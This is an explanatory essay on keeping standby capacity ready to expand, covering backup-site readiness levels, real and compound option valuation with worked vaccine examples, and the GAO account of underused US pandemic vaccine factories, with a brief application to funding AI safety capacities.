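# Staged Investment and Standby Capacity: Keeping the Ability to Expand Quickly, from Vaccine Factories to AI Safety

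## Cold, warm and hot standby, and investment in stages

Standby capacity is the people, equipment, rules or contracts that an organisation keeps so that a larger effort can start sooner than it could from nothing. One example is a vaccine plant at Bilthoven in the Netherlands. During the COVID-19 pandemic, companies developed vaccines fairly quickly, but factories in the European Union could not make enough. In June 2023 the EU agency HaDEA signed a contract with the plant's operator, Bilthoven Biologicals, and several other manufacturers to keep production lines ready for the next emergency. Between emergencies the companies must keep facilities up to date, train staff and monitor supply chains, with stockpiles where necessary, according to HaDEA's *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023). Once the EU recognises an emergency, the European Commission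 can order vaccines and the lines start. Bilthoven Biologicals has since opened a new production plant and filling line, which could make more than 300 million doses a year in an emergency, according to Utrecht Science Park's *Bilthoven Biologicals opens Pandemic Preparedness Vaccine Facilities*. In quieter years the company expects partnerships with other vaccine producers to keep the lines ready.

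Anyone who pays for standby capacity must decide how ready to be, and what that readiness is worth if the emergency never comes. Reliability engineers, who study how and when equipment fails, have worked on the first question for spare parts and backup systems. Economists have worked on the second for investments that a firm can make in stages.

### Levels of readiness

If a government office runs its invoicing on computers in one building and the building floods, the office needs somewhere else to run the system. The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts possible backup sites by how ready they are.

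| Backup site | What stands ready | Cost | Setup time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Space, electric power and climate control, but no computers | Low | Long |
| Warm | Some or all of the hardware, software and telecommunications | Medium | Medium |
| Hot | All of the hardware, with supporting infrastructure and staff | Medium to high | Short |
| Mirrored | An identical copy of the main site, with data copied in real time | Highest | Almost none |

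The last column is close to what planners call lead time, which is the time from the decision to expand to working capacity at scale. Further down the table, the cost rises and the lead time falls. The right choice depends on how long the office can wait, so NIST has agencies work out that limit first. In its worked example, which uses invented times, an agency can go 72 hours without its invoicing system but only 30 hours without the system that prepares its reports. A cold site that takes two weeks to equip is too slow for both systems, however cheap it is. A mirrored site is fast enough for both, but the agency would be spending more than it needs to on the invoicing system.

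The same choice applies to equipment. An office that buys replacement computers only after the flood spends nothing in advance but has to wait for shipment and setup. An office that stores spare computers can start sooner, but it has paid for machines it may never use, and NIST warns that they can become obsolete in storage.

Lead time starts at the decision to act, so it also leaves out the time taken to notice the problem. QNX's *Cold, warm, and hot standby* (2024) describes cold standby for a failed computer program as beginning when the failure is noticed; only then does the system load a new copy, initialise it and bring it into service. An organisation with an excellent hot site can still lose a week because nobody declared the emergency.

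Reliability engineers define cold, warm and hot a little differently, by how fast a spare wears out while it waits. A hot spare runs under the same stress as the working part and fails at the same rate. A warm spare can fail while it waits, but at a lower rate. Models usually assume that a cold spare cannot fail before it is switched on, an assumption that *Large-scale benchmarking of multi-objective soft-computing metaheuristics for redundancy allocation* (2025) describes as "ideal". *On Optimal Operational Sequence of Components in a Warm Standby System* (2017) explains that, under this assumption, a cold standby system lasts for the sum of its parts' lives, while a hot one lasts only as long as its longest-lived part. Two pumps that would last three and five years in use would therefore keep a system running for eight years if one were a cold spare for the other, but for only five if both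 ran from the start.

Hot spares restore service quickly, but keeping them running usually costs much more than keeping them cold, and the working stress ages them before they are needed. Levitin, Xing and Dai (2014) describe this tradeoff in *Cold vs. hot standby mission operation cost minimization for 1-out-of-N systems*, which covers systems that work as long as one of their parts does. The designer therefore weighs the losses from a slow restart against the cost of keeping spares running. There can also be more than three levels of readiness. In *Optimal choice of standby modes in 1-out-of-N system*, Levitin, Xing and colleagues (2015) choose among several standby modes for each spare part.

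The assumption that cold spares do not age is doubtful even for machines. *Statistical analysis of redundant systems with "warm" stand-by units* (2007) notes that a cold unit may fail more often during and after switching because it is not "warmed" enough. For factories and teams, the opposite is probably closer to the truth, because idleness causes much of the damage. Operators find other jobs, suppliers drop the account, and those who stay get out of practice. The EU's contracts include staff training, which suggests that idle plants do not stay ready without upkeep. CSL Seqirus (2026), an influenza vaccine maker, calls its seasonal production a "warm base" that keeps staff, production lines and key components ready for a pandemic. The company has an interest in this description because it sells such readiness, but it is plausible that regular production helps maintain the ability to respond.

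For an organisation, cold standby means being dormant and needing a restart, warm standby means running at a low level with the ability to expand, and hot standby means running at full scale. The yearly cost still rises from cold to hot, as it does for computers. But a cold factory or a disbanded team is less likely than a cold pump to work when needed, and comparing only costs and lead times does not account for this.

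### The right to act later

The payer's position resembles that of someone who buys a financial option, a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price up to a given date. The holder pays for this right at the start. Using the option is called exercising it, and the fixed price is called the exercise price. If the holder has not exercised the option by the given date, it expires and the holder loses only what it cost.

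Trigeorgis's *Real Options* gives the example of an oil company with a one-year lease on undeveloped land. The lease is an option to develop the land within the year, and its exercise price is the cost of wells, roads and a processing plant. In one of the book's numerical examples, that cost is $104 million, and a year later the project will be worth $180 million if the oil price has risen or $60 million if it has fallen, with equal chances.

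A company that had committed to building would gain $76 million in the good case and lose $44 million in the bad one, an average gain of $16 million. A company that held only the right to build would gain the same $76 million in the good case and would not build in the bad one. Its average gain would be $38 million before the cost of the lease, and the extra $22 million comes entirely from being able to choose not to build. This arithmetic leaves out interest and risk, which a proper valuation would include.

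That freedom has value because the future is uncertain. If the project were sure to be worth $120 million, the average of the two cases, both companies would build and gain $16 million. If it could instead be worth either $220 million or $20 million, the average would be the same, and the committed company would still expect to gain $16 million. The company with the lease would expect to gain $58 million. A wider spread helps the company with the lease because it gains more in the good case and can avoid the larger loss in the bad one.

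The lease helps only if the company learns which way the price has gone before the lease runs out, and acts on what it learns. Much of the practical difficulty of standby capacity is in meeting these two conditions. If the news comes a month after expiry, or if the board cannot agree to build, the money spent on the lease is wasted.

Trigeorgis adds that a company that builds immediately gives up the chance to wait and see, so it should do so only when the project's value exceeds the outlay by a substantial margin. This is sound advice for an oil field, where the oil stays in the ground, but weaker for a vaccine, since more people die with each month of waiting after an outbreak. In such cases, waiting for better evidence does little harm only if production can expand quickly afterwards, and standby capacity is one way to make that possible.

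### Real options and compound options

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make a later investment in something other than a financial asset. Some real options come with ownership, such as the option to shut a mine while prices are low and reopen it later. Others cost money to create. A firm may choose a more expensive plant design because it allows more output later, or build a small plant in a new region so that it is already there if the market grows. The small plant may lose money on its own accounts and still be worth building, because those accounts leave out the value of being able to expand.

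The Bilthoven arrangement fits this description fairly well. The price of the option is whatever the EU pays in quiet years. Neither side had disclosed that figure when the companies signed, according to Fick's Reuters report, *EU secures vaccine deals with Pfizer and others for future pandemic*. Exercising the option means deciding to buy vaccines and start the lines. The option expires when the contract ends. Reig Jofre, a Spanish company in the same scheme, told Fick that its reservation runs for four years and can be extended to eight at most.

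Holders of a share option can count on receiving the shares almost at once when they exercise it, but holders of a real option get the plant, doses or trained staff only after a lead time, and may not get them at all if the line fails to start. Most real options also have no market price, so the holder has to estimate what the option is worth.

Many investments are made as a series of payments. An oil company, for example, explores first, then builds roads and other infrastructure, then builds the processing plant, and it earns nothing until the plant is finished. It can stop after any step and lose only what it has already spent. If exploration finds little oil, the company can stop before paying for the roads. Such a project is a compound option, meaning an option whose exercise yields another option. Paying for exploration buys the right to build the roads, and building the roads buys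 the right to build the plant. *Real Options for Investment Valuation*, a textbook chapter, describes the whole project as a stream of option purchases and exercises.

Standby contracts also form chains of this kind. The US government's biomedical preparedness agency has held agreements with the influenza vaccine maker Seqirus since 2006, and in 2022 it renewed them for another five years (Seqirus, 2022). Each renewal preserves the agency's right to call on the factory and its chance to renew again. If the agency had let the agreements lapse, it might have found no factory ready when it next wanted one.

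A manager can defend almost any small, disappointing project as an option on something larger. One way to test this claim is to ask the manager to describe a future in which the project would expand and another in which it would not. A project that would expand in every case should probably be built at full size now, while one that would never expand has to be justified by its own results.

### What a small early investment buys

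Some early spending buys information. An exploratory well shows how much oil there is, and a pilot plant shows whether a new refining process works. The information is valuable only if it could change the next decision. The company can then dismiss the drilling crew and keep most of the benefit until conditions change enough to make the finding out of date. But the well does little to help a refinery start sooner.

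Other spending buys a shorter lead time. Keeping a warm vaccine line staffed is a clear example. It reveals almost nothing about whether a pandemic will come or which virus will cause it, and the benefit fades after the payments stop. The buyer therefore has to pay every year, whereas an exploratory well is paid for only once.

A third purchase is a place in the queue for scarce inputs. NIST warns that several customers may contract with one vendor for the same backup site, and that a disaster affecting many of them at once may leave the site unable to take them all. It advises customers to negotiate in advance how the vendor will set priorities. It gives similar advice about replacement equipment, since an agreement with the supplier can put the customer ahead of ordinary orders. The European Commission (2022) applied the same idea in its call for vaccine manufacturers, which aimed to reserve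 manufacturing capacity and obtain a priority right to use it in an emergency. A place in the queue can be very cheap because it may be only a signed agreement. The agreement matters most when everyone needs the same thing at once, but that is also when the supplier will find it hardest to honour.

Priority, unlike the other two, can leave other buyers worse off. When the EU signed its contracts, Mohga Kamal-Yanni of the People's Vaccine Alliance, a campaign group, told Reuters that developing countries had gone to the back of the queue in the last pandemic and that the EU seemed to be planning the same again. Her objection is strong when a contract only changes the order in which an existing factory serves its customers, but weaker when it leads a company to build or keep a line it otherwise wouldn't have, because then there are more doses to share. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which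 kind a given contract is.

One payment can buy several benefits, such as speed, priority and information, but buyers can confuse them, paying for one and relying on another. The Bilthoven contract secures speed and priority but provides very little information. A successful pilot provides information, but a government that then closes it may still believe it could repeat the work quickly, even though the people who did it have left.

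AI safety raises the same problem in a harder form. Strong evidence that frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at a given time) is dangerous may come late and leave little time to act, but building every safeguard at full scale beforehand would be expensive and perhaps politically impossible. Governments, companies and research groups might instead keep some safety capacities small now and expand them when such evidence appears. The candidates include expert evaluators, legal powers to inspect or halt a project, technical means of slowing development, safety research, and security against theft. Some of these may last for years as a statute or a signed contract. Others may depend on people who are already doing the work, and a small version of those could preserve much less capacity than one would expect from its budget.

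## How to calculate what a small early investment is worth

Suppose a government estimates a 20% chance that a new animal disease will start spreading among people. A factory able to make enough vaccine costs $60 million. If the disease spreads and the factory opens in time, it prevents harm that the government values at $200 million. If the disease never spreads, the factory is worth nothing. These figures are imaginary, and the example leaves out interest to keep the arithmetic simple.

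### Four ways to prepare

If the government builds now, it pays 60 in every case and gains 200 in one case out of five. The average gain is 0.2 × 200 = 40, so building now loses 20 on average.

If the government makes no early investment and starts building only after the disease has spread, it pays the 60 only when the factory is needed. But the factory opens late and recovers only 40% of the value, or 80, which leaves a net gain of 20. Since the disease spreads one time in five, the expected value of waiting is 4.

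A warm base costs 10 now and lets the government expand fast enough to gain the full 200. If the disease spreads, which has a 20% chance, the government pays 60 to expand and has a net gain of 140. The expected gain is 0.2 × 140 = 28, or 18 after paying for the warm base.

The government may also be able to put off paying for the warm base until it knows more. Suppose an early signal, such as a cluster of infected farm workers, has a 40% chance of appearing. If it appears, the disease has a 50% chance of spreading. If it doesn't, the disease never spreads, so the overall chance of spread is still 20%. The government spends 2 now on a small team that watches for the signal and keeps a contract for the warm base ready to sign. It pays the 10 for the warm base only if the signal appears.

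| Plan | Calculation | Average value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Build in full now | 0.2 × 200 − 60 | −20 |
| Wait and start cold | 0.2 × (80 − 60) | 4 |
| Warm base now | 0.2 × (200 − 60) − 10 | 18 |
| Watch, then warm base after a signal | 0.4 × (0.5 × 140 − 10) − 2 | 22 |

The staged plan does better than the immediate warm base because it avoids paying 10 in the 60% of cases where no signal appears. That saves 6 on average, which is more than the 2 the team costs.

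The staged plan is a compound option, like the oil company's project. Paying 2 buys the right to set up the warm base in time, paying 10 buys the right to expand quickly, and paying 60 buys the vaccine. Valuing such a chain means working backward from the last step. Once the signal has appeared, the right to expand is worth 0.5 × 140 = 70, far more than its price of 10, so the government should pay. The chance of getting that far is 40%, so today the plan is worth 0.4 × (70 − 10) = 24, against a price of 2. If the signal raised the chance of an epidemic only to 5%, the right to expand would be worth 7. The government should then not pay the 10, and would lose only the initial 2.

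Drug companies make this kind of choice repeatedly. *Modeling sequential R&D investments* (Hauschild and Reimsbach, 2014) describes a drug that needs six stages of work over 12 years, at a total cost of about $47 million. The payoff could be anything from $4 million to more than $2 billion, and the company can drop the drug if its prospects worsen.

### When the bill comes every year

The invented government pays for its warm base once. Real standby contracts cost money every year, and the emergency may come next year or in 40 years. The calculation then needs five quantities:

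- **h**, the chance of need: the probability that an emergency calls for the capacity in a given year.
- **w**, timely use: the probability that someone recognises the need and acts early enough for the capacity to help.
- **q**, readiness: the probability that the capacity works as planned.
- **G**, the gain from readiness: how much better the outcome is with working standby capacity than with a start from nothing.
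- **m**, the holding cost: what it costs each year to keep the capacity ready.

G measures the improvement over starting from nothing, so it can be much smaller than the harm at stake. In the vaccine example, the government ends up 140 ahead with the warm base and 20 ahead with a cold start, so G is 120, not 200. *The Options to Expand and to Abandon*, a valuation textbook chapter, advises managers to check whether the later investment requires the first. If they could expand just as well without the first investment, G is close to zero, however promising the expansion looks.

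In an average year the capacity brings a gain of h × w × q × G and costs m. To turn this into a value, suppose that the need arises only once, and that the arrangement ends when it does. Let r be the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the payer marks down later gains and costs, and let A be what the arrangement is worth today. Over a short stretch of time, a fraction Δ of a year, the payer expects to gain hwqGΔ and pays mΔ. The need fails to arise with probability 1 − hΔ, and the payer is then in the same position as before, with an arrangement still worth A. Because that moment lies a little in the future, the payer counts it at 1 − rΔ of its full amount. So

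A = (hwqG − m)Δ + (1 − hΔ)(1 − rΔ)A

Multiplying out, dropping the tiny term in Δ² and collecting the terms in A gives

A = (hwqG − m) / (r + h)

The denominator is always positive, so holding is worthwhile whenever **hwqG exceeds m**. The discount rate affects how much the arrangement is worth but not whether it is worth keeping. The denominator is r + h because a payment ten years away is discounted both for the delay and for the chance that an emergency has ended the arrangement by then. *Sequential Investment Options*, a textbook chapter on staged projects, similarly adds the chance that a stage fails completely to the interest rate. If the capacity survives an emergency and stands ready for the next one, the denominator is r alone, which makes the arrangement worth more but doesn't change the test for keeping it.

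Setting up the capacity is a separate decision, and the payer should do it only if A exceeds the set-up cost. Suppose G is $10 billion, h is 4%, w is 0.5, r is 4% and setting up costs $400 million. The table compares a payer who spends $60 million a year on upkeep with one who tries to maintain the capacity on $4 million.

| | Well-funded | Underfunded |
|---|---|---|
| Holding cost, m | $60 million | $4 million |
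| Readiness, q | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Expected yearly gain, hwqG | $160 million | $20 million |
| Value of holding, A | $1,250 million | $200 million |
| Value less set-up cost | $850 million | −$200 million |

The underfunded version costs more than it is worth once the set-up cost is counted, even though it passes the yearly test. Its expected gain of $20 million a year exceeds its $4 million upkeep, and each dollar of upkeep brings $5 of expected gain, against less than $3 in the well-funded version. But the $400 million set-up cost is equivalent to a further (r + h) × 400 = $32 million a year over the life of the arrangement, which raises the yearly cost to $36 million. When the emergency comes, the underfunded version fails nine times out of ten, and the payer has then wasted both the set-up cost and the upkeep.

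A payer who has already spent the $400 million cannot get it back, and should compare only future costs and benefits. Even the underfunded version is then worth keeping, but restoring the upkeep is much better because another $56 million a year raises the expected gain by $140 million. This depends on how readiness changes with funding, which we can learn only from experience with real factories and expert teams. If a half-funded team keeps most of its skill, cutting the budget is sensible. If readiness collapses when activity falls below some minimum, a payer who cannot afford that minimum probably should not set up the capacity at all.

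### A formula for options on options

Economists have a more general formula for chains of payments like the vaccine plan. Geske (1979), in *The valuation of compound options*, extended the Black–Scholes model, the standard method for pricing a simple option, to compound options. For a staged project, suppose that the holder can pay D at time T₁ to keep the project alive, and then K at time T₂ to finish it. The finished project would be worth V today, and V moves at random until T₂. The formula, which Kwok, in *Compound options*, states for financial options, gives the value C of the whole chain:

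C = V e^(−yT₂) N₂(a₁, b₁; ρ) − K e^(−rT₂) N₂(a₂, b₂; ρ) − D e^(−rT₁) N(a₂)

with

a₁ = [ln(V/B) + (r − y + σ²/2)T₁] / (σ√T₁) and a₂ = a₁ − σ√T₁

b₁ = [ln(V/K) + (r − y + σ²/2)T₂] / (σ√T₂) and b₂ = b₁ − σ√T₂

ρ = √(T₁/T₂)

Here r is the interest rate on a safe loan, and y is the income a finished project would pay each year, as a share of its value. The volatility, σ, measures how widely V swings from year to year. N(x) is the probability that a variable following the standard bell curve falls below x, and N₂ is the probability that two such variables, with correlation ρ, both fall below their limits. B is the break-even value, meaning the value of the finished project at T₁ that makes the right to finish it worth exactly D. The holder should pay D if the project is worth more than B and abandon it if it is worth less.

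The three terms have direct counterparts in the vaccine plan.

| Term | What it measures | In the vaccine plan |
|---|---|---|
| V e^(−yT₂) N₂(a₁, b₁; ρ) | Value received, counting only the cases where the holder makes both payments | 0.2 × 200 = 40 |
| K e^(−rT₂) N₂(a₂, b₂; ρ) | Expected cost of the final payment | 0.2 × 60 = 12 |
| D e^(−rT₁) N(a₂) | Expected cost of the middle payment | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

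Subtracting the two costs from the value received gives 40 − 12 − 4 = 24, which matches the earlier figure for the right that the government buys for 2. Apart from discounting, the main difference is that the government supplies the probabilities in the vaccine plan, while the formula calculates them from the volatility, the interest rate and the distance between today's value and the payments.

*Sequential Investment Options* works through an example in which a project is worth 100 today (V) and requires payments of 20 after one year (D) and 80 after two years (K). The safe rate and the payout rate are both 4%, and the volatility is 20%. The three terms of the formula are about 48.7, 32.5 and 9.0, and subtracting the last two from the first makes the chain worth 7.18. The middle payment breaks even when the project is worth 99.58, so the holder should make it if the project is still worth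 100 after a year. A firm bound by contract to make both payments would expect to lose about 0.75 on the same project, so the whole value comes from being free to stop.

### Assumptions that fail for public safety

The formula doesn't need a forecast of how fast the project's value will grow, because a dealer could, in principle, reproduce the option's payoffs by holding a changing mixture of the underlying asset and borrowed money. If the option cost more or less than the mixture, traders could profit from the difference until it disappeared. This argument needs an asset that people can buy and sell. *The Valuation of Sequential Exchange Opportunities* (Carr, 1988) generalises the formula to cases where the payments are uncertain too. It assumes that there are no trading costs, that the times and terms of each exchange are known in advance, and that investors agree on the volatility. Carr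 adjusts the formula for ordinary investment projects because their revenues and costs are not prices of traded assets.

Unlike industrial research, an oil field comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because oil has a market price. Hauschild and Reimsbach concede that no perfect market exists for something as unusual as an unfinished drug. They suggest using a traded asset whose price moves closely with the project's value, and treating the resulting value as an upper limit. Even a substitute like this is hard to find for a prevented epidemic. A vaccine maker's share price reflects the company's expected profits, which may have little to do with the harm its vaccines prevent.

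*Real Options Analysis and the Assumptions of Corporate Finance* rejects this kind of objection. It calls the complaint that real assets do not trade "completely unfounded" wherever a manager can already use discounted cash flow, the ordinary method of adding up a project's future income after marking down the later years. A manager who accepts that method's assumptions has already accepted those that option pricing needs. The reply is reasonable for a company whose investors want it to maximise the value of its projects. It does not help a health ministry, which has no such investors and no sales income to discount.

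Volatility is similarly hard to estimate. *The Options to Expand and to Abandon* gives a hypothetical example in which Ambev, a Brazilian drinks company, considers selling a soft drink in a few large American cities before deciding whether to sell it nationwide. Taken alone, the limited launch loses $100 million. The right to expand is worth $203 million, so the whole plan is worth $103 million. The $203 million figure assumes a volatility of 35%, taken from small drinks companies with traded shares, and a five-year limit on the decision, which the chapter describes as arbitrary. A ministry preparing for a disease that has never spread among people has no similar companies to take a volatility from.

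The result can depend on such choices, though not always by much. Adkins and Paxson (2016), in *Sequential Investments with Stage Specific Risks and Drifts*, value a mobile payments project at €22.10 million if volatility stays at 54%, and at €20.14 million if it falls in steps to 35% as the project nears completion. The difference of about 10% is small compared with the uncertainty in most estimates of harm. *Reconciling Real Option Models* makes a more basic complaint, following Borison, that it is inconsistent to put subjective estimates into a formula whose logic depends on market trading. Borison (2003), in *Real Options Analysis*, adds that users of these methods often leave their assumptions unstated, and that different methods can rest on contradictory assumptions.

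Two further assumptions in Geske's formula fit emergencies poorly. The first is that the holder can act only at T₁ and T₂, whereas an epidemic may require a decision at any time. Partly for this reason, *Sequential Investment Options* calls the formula "at best a first estimate" for long-lived projects. If the holder can make the final payment at any time after the middle one, the value in the chapter's example rises from 7.18 to about 7.86. The second assumption is that V moves in many small steps, whereas the value of a vaccine factory may stay near zero for years and then jump within weeks.

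The formula also leaves out w and q. It assumes that the holder always notices when V has risen far enough and always receives the finished project after paying. For public safety, it is more useful for understanding the structure of the problem than for producing numbers. A tree with openly stated probabilities, like the one for the vaccine plan, is less elegant but easier to check. Hauschild and Reimsbach also prefer trees for practical reasons. They cite a survey in which about a quarter of research managers at leading drug and biotechnology companies used real options methods, and they name complexity and a lack of transparency among the main obstacles.

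### Does more uncertainty help?

The oil lease was worth more when the project's possible values were further apart. The same is true of the vaccine example if the average harm stays the same. Suppose the disease has a 10% chance of spreading but would do harm of 400 instead of 200. Building now still loses 20, but the immediate warm base is worth 0.1 × (400 − 60) − 10 = 24, up from 18. If the disease instead had a 40% chance of spreading and would do harm of 100, the warm base would be worth only 6. Standby capacity is therefore best suited to rare and severe dangers, provided it works when they arrive.

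Uncertainty about the odds does not change the value of the warm base if the average chance stays the same. Suppose the government thinks the chance is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. The warm base is worth 4 in the first case and 32 in the second, which averages to the same 18. A study that showed which chance was correct would be worth nothing here, because the warm base is the best of the three unstaged plans in both cases. *The Options to Expand and to Abandon* makes a related distinction for companies. A market test gives a range of estimates for demand today, but an option's value depends on how much demand may change before the decision.

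Waiting also has no value for resolving some kinds of uncertainty. Hauschild and Reimsbach separate market uncertainty, which usually resolves with time, from technical uncertainty, which only doing the work can reduce. A government may learn about a disease by waiting, but it will not learn whether its vaccine line can restart unless somebody tries to restart it.

More uncertainty can lower the value of an option. The relevant volatility in Carr's formula is that of the ratio between the project's value and its cost. If the two tend to rise together, larger swings in one can make them move more alike, so the ratio varies less. Suppose costs have a volatility of 40%, the project's value has a volatility of 20%, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The volatility of the ratio is then about 27%. If the volatility of the project's value rises to 30%, the volatility of the ratio falls to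 about 24%, and the option is worth less. Something similar could happen in a pandemic, when vaccine is most valuable just as every country is bidding for the same vials and staff. An agreement that fixes the price in advance would remove this link between value and cost.

### How far guessed probabilities carry the result

Nobody can measure the yearly chance of an unprecedented emergency. The chapter on the Ambev launch accepts that managers can choose inputs to support whatever conclusion they like, but argues that "an estimate is better than no estimate at all". This is true only if others can challenge the estimate. A single figure is easy to manipulate, and calculating how wrong it would have to be to change the decision is usually more informative.

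In the vaccine example, the immediate warm base is better than both a cold start and building in full when the chance of an epidemic is between about 8% and 83%. Two advisers who put the chance at 15% and 50% can therefore both support the warm base without agreeing on the probability.

The $10 billion example is more sensitive to error because the test multiplies four guesses together: h, w, q and G. The expected yearly gain is $160 million. It must exceed $60 million to justify keeping an existing capacity and $92 million to justify creating a new one. If any one of the guesses is halved, the gain falls to $80 million, and the payer should keep an existing capacity but not create a new one. If two are halved, the gain is $40 million and neither is worthwhile. With the other figures unchanged, creating a new capacity pays only if the need arises at a rate of at least 2.1% a year, or about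 once in 47 years. Experts can debate whether the rate is that high even when they cannot agree on a precise figure.

Uncertainty about h lowers the value of setting up. If the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the average is still 4%. The arrangement loses $400 million over its life at 1% and gains $2,000 million at 7%, for an average gain of $800 million. A known rate of 4% gives $1,250 million. The average is lower partly because a high rate tends to end the arrangement sooner, leaving fewer years in which to collect.

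Years without an emergency should lower a payer's estimate of the average rate, but only slowly. After ten such years, a payer who started with those equal odds should put the average at about 3.1%, which still justifies holding. It would take about 40 quiet years for the average to fall below 1.5%, where the expected gain no longer covers the holding cost. On these numbers, five uneventful years alone do not justify cancelling the contract, though a treasury may have other good reasons to do so.

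G should be the average gain over all possible emergencies, which can be very different from the gain in a typical one. Suppose nine emergencies out of ten would produce a gain of $1 billion and the tenth a gain of $91 billion. The average is $10 billion, so holding passes the test, although the capacity would not pay for itself in nine out of ten emergencies. An advocate can use the same arithmetic to justify almost any budget by imagining a terrible enough rare case, so the largest figure in the calculation needs the most scrutiny.

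### Disaster without warning

The vaccine plan assumes that the signal never misses an epidemic. Suppose instead that it appears in only a fraction s of epidemics, that false alarms are as common as before, and that the government has to start cold when it gets no signal. The staged plan is then worth 22 × s. It does better than the immediate warm base only if the signal catches at least 82% of epidemics. If the signal catches fewer than about 18%, the staged plan is worse than waiting and starting cold without a team.

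The immediate warm base also needs a warning, though the warning can come later, because somebody still has to decide to expand. The holding rule accounts for this through w. With the well-funded figures, holding is worthwhile only if w exceeds about 0.19, and setting up is worthwhile only if w exceeds about 0.29. If w is zero, the payer loses the $400 million set-up cost and another $750 million of upkeep in present value. Better upkeep cannot avoid this loss, because q multiplies w, and even a perfectly ready factory prevents no additional harm if nobody calls on it in time.

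A payer who expects little or no warning has three sensible choices. One is to keep the capacity running at full scale, so there is no need to decide to expand. If full-scale capacity always works and brings the same gain of $10 billion, it is worth up to 0.04 × 10 billion = $400 million a year. When w is 0.5, it is better than the warm base if it costs less than $300 million a year. When w is 0.1, the warm base costs $60 million a year but is worth only $32 million, so only full-scale capacity is worth considering.

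The payer could also buy earlier warning or faster decisions. In the well-funded case, raising w from 0.5 to 0.6 adds $32 million a year to the expected gain, while raising readiness from 0.8 to 0.9 adds $20 million. The next dollar could therefore be better spent on disease surveillance, or on a rule agreed in advance about when to expand, than on another shift of staff.

If the payer can afford neither, holding nothing may be best. In the vaccine example, when no warning arrives in time for the warm base to help, the government should build in full if the chance of an epidemic is above one third. At 20%, it should wait and start cold, even though most of the harm from an epidemic would then occur before the factory opened.

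## Vaccine factories paid to stay ready

The U.S. government was much like the underfunded payer in the $400 million example. Starting in 2012, it spent about $400 million on three sites that it expected to make vaccines quickly in a pandemic. Before COVID-19, it ordered only about $4 million of work a year from them on average, and when the pandemic came, none of them could reliably supply the country. The European Union has since tried a different design, in which it pays companies for a priority claim on factories that normally make other products.

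### Three American sites

During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, American manufacturers produced a vaccine, but it did not become widely available until the virus had spread through the population. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) concluded that the country needed faster ways to make vaccines, and in 2012 it created the Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing. BARDA, the department's biomedical preparedness agency, signed contracts with three organisations: Emergent, which had a plant in Baltimore; Novartis, whose influenza vaccine business in North Carolina later became part of CSL Seqirus; and the Texas A&M University System.

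GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives the fullest account of what followed. The contracts called for at least 50 million finished doses of influenza vaccine within four months of the start of a pandemic. Between pandemics, BARDA expected the sites to help other developers, for example by making small batches for clinical trials, and to train workers for the industry. The sites could also serve commercial customers, as long as they made their influenza capacity available when HHS asked.

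| Site | Government spending on set-up ($ million) | Site's own share of set-up ($ million) | Government orders before COVID-19 ($ million) | Government payments to reserve capacity, 2020–21 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent | 136.7 | 62.0 | 32.1 | 506.4 |
| CSL Seqirus | 89.6 | 30.9 | 0 | None (left in 2018) |
| Texas A&M | 176.7 | 112.0 | 1.1 | 272.4 |
| Total | 403.0 | 204.9 | 33.2 | 778.8 |

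The set-up money paid for new and refitted buildings, equipment and training programmes. Emergent, for instance, roughly doubled its production capacity. But BARDA then placed only six orders before the pandemic, all small. Five went to Emergent, for work such as making batches of experimental Ebola and Zika vaccines. Texas A&M received one, connected with an anthrax vaccine, and CSL Seqirus received none. Emergent and Texas A&M had government work at the same time for only 18 months, from April 2016 to September 2017.

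Officials from BARDA and one of the sites told GAO that keeping one facility ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year. Three facilities would therefore have needed $90 million to $180 million a year, and BARDA's orders came to 2% to 4% of that. In 2018, a joint review by BARDA and the Department of Defense found that two of the sites were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%. A separate factory that the Department of Defense had set up in Florida was using about 38%, which the reviewers still considered far too little.

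BARDA knew about the problem and sought money to sustain the sites, but HHS left that money out of its budgets for 2018 to 2020. The contracts also required BARDA to pay a site a yearly fee once it officially declared the site ready to provide services to developers. BARDA did not have the money for these fees, and its officials told GAO that they therefore avoided making the declaration, even though this damaged their relations with the sites.

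### Capacity and capability

GAO distinguishes between capacity and capability, both of which the government needed from the sites. Capacity means the buildings and equipment for making a vaccine. Capability means the skilled workers, materials and quality control systems needed to make it reliably, in large amounts and to the required standard. The government bought a good deal of capacity but very little capability.

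According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates vaccines in the United States, a factory making vaccines at commercial scale must keep quality high at large volumes and complete many rounds of process validation to show that its process gives an acceptable product every time. Workers learn to do this by making large batches. Making small batches for clinical trials is useful practice, but BARDA officials said this experience did not necessarily carry over to commercial scale.

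In the holding rule, capability largely determines readiness, q. A factory's size, which limits how many doses it could deliver, is easy to measure, but its readiness is much harder to observe. BARDA officials told GAO that it was difficult to assess a site that was not making a product, so they inspected sites without orders less often and less thoroughly. One site said that its meetings with BARDA became more substantive only after it received an order. A payer who cuts the work to save money may therefore also lose the means of finding out how the cut has affected readiness.

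For the most part, the American sites had never produced vaccines at commercial scale under the programme, so they had little skill at that scale to lose through disuse. A payer who takes on an experienced factory starts with that skill in place, and maintaining it may take less work than training a new factory.

### Why outside customers stayed away

BARDA had hoped that private customers would supply most of the regular work. Drug developers would rent space at the sites, the staff would gain experience, and the government would pay less to keep the sites open. This rarely happened, for two main reasons.

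Officials from two sites told GAO that customers feared losing their production slots when the government needed the factory. For a small company halfway through a clinical trial, that could be disastrous. BARDA had paid for the government's power to take over the sites, but that power made them less attractive to the customers whose work would have kept them in practice. BARDA officials pointed out that this risk exists at other factories too, because the Defense Production Act allows the government to require any company to put its emergency orders first. But customers probably worry more about a factory whose stated purpose is to respond to emergencies.

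The other reason was that the sites had no established record of making FDA-approved products. Customers expected an inexperienced factory to cause delays, which reduce the profit from a new product. Profits were already thin because medical products against biological and similar threats had little or no commercial market, according to a 2016 study for the Department of Defense. Without customers, the sites couldn't gain the experience they needed to attract them. BARDA could have solved this by placing enough orders of its own, but it didn't have the money.

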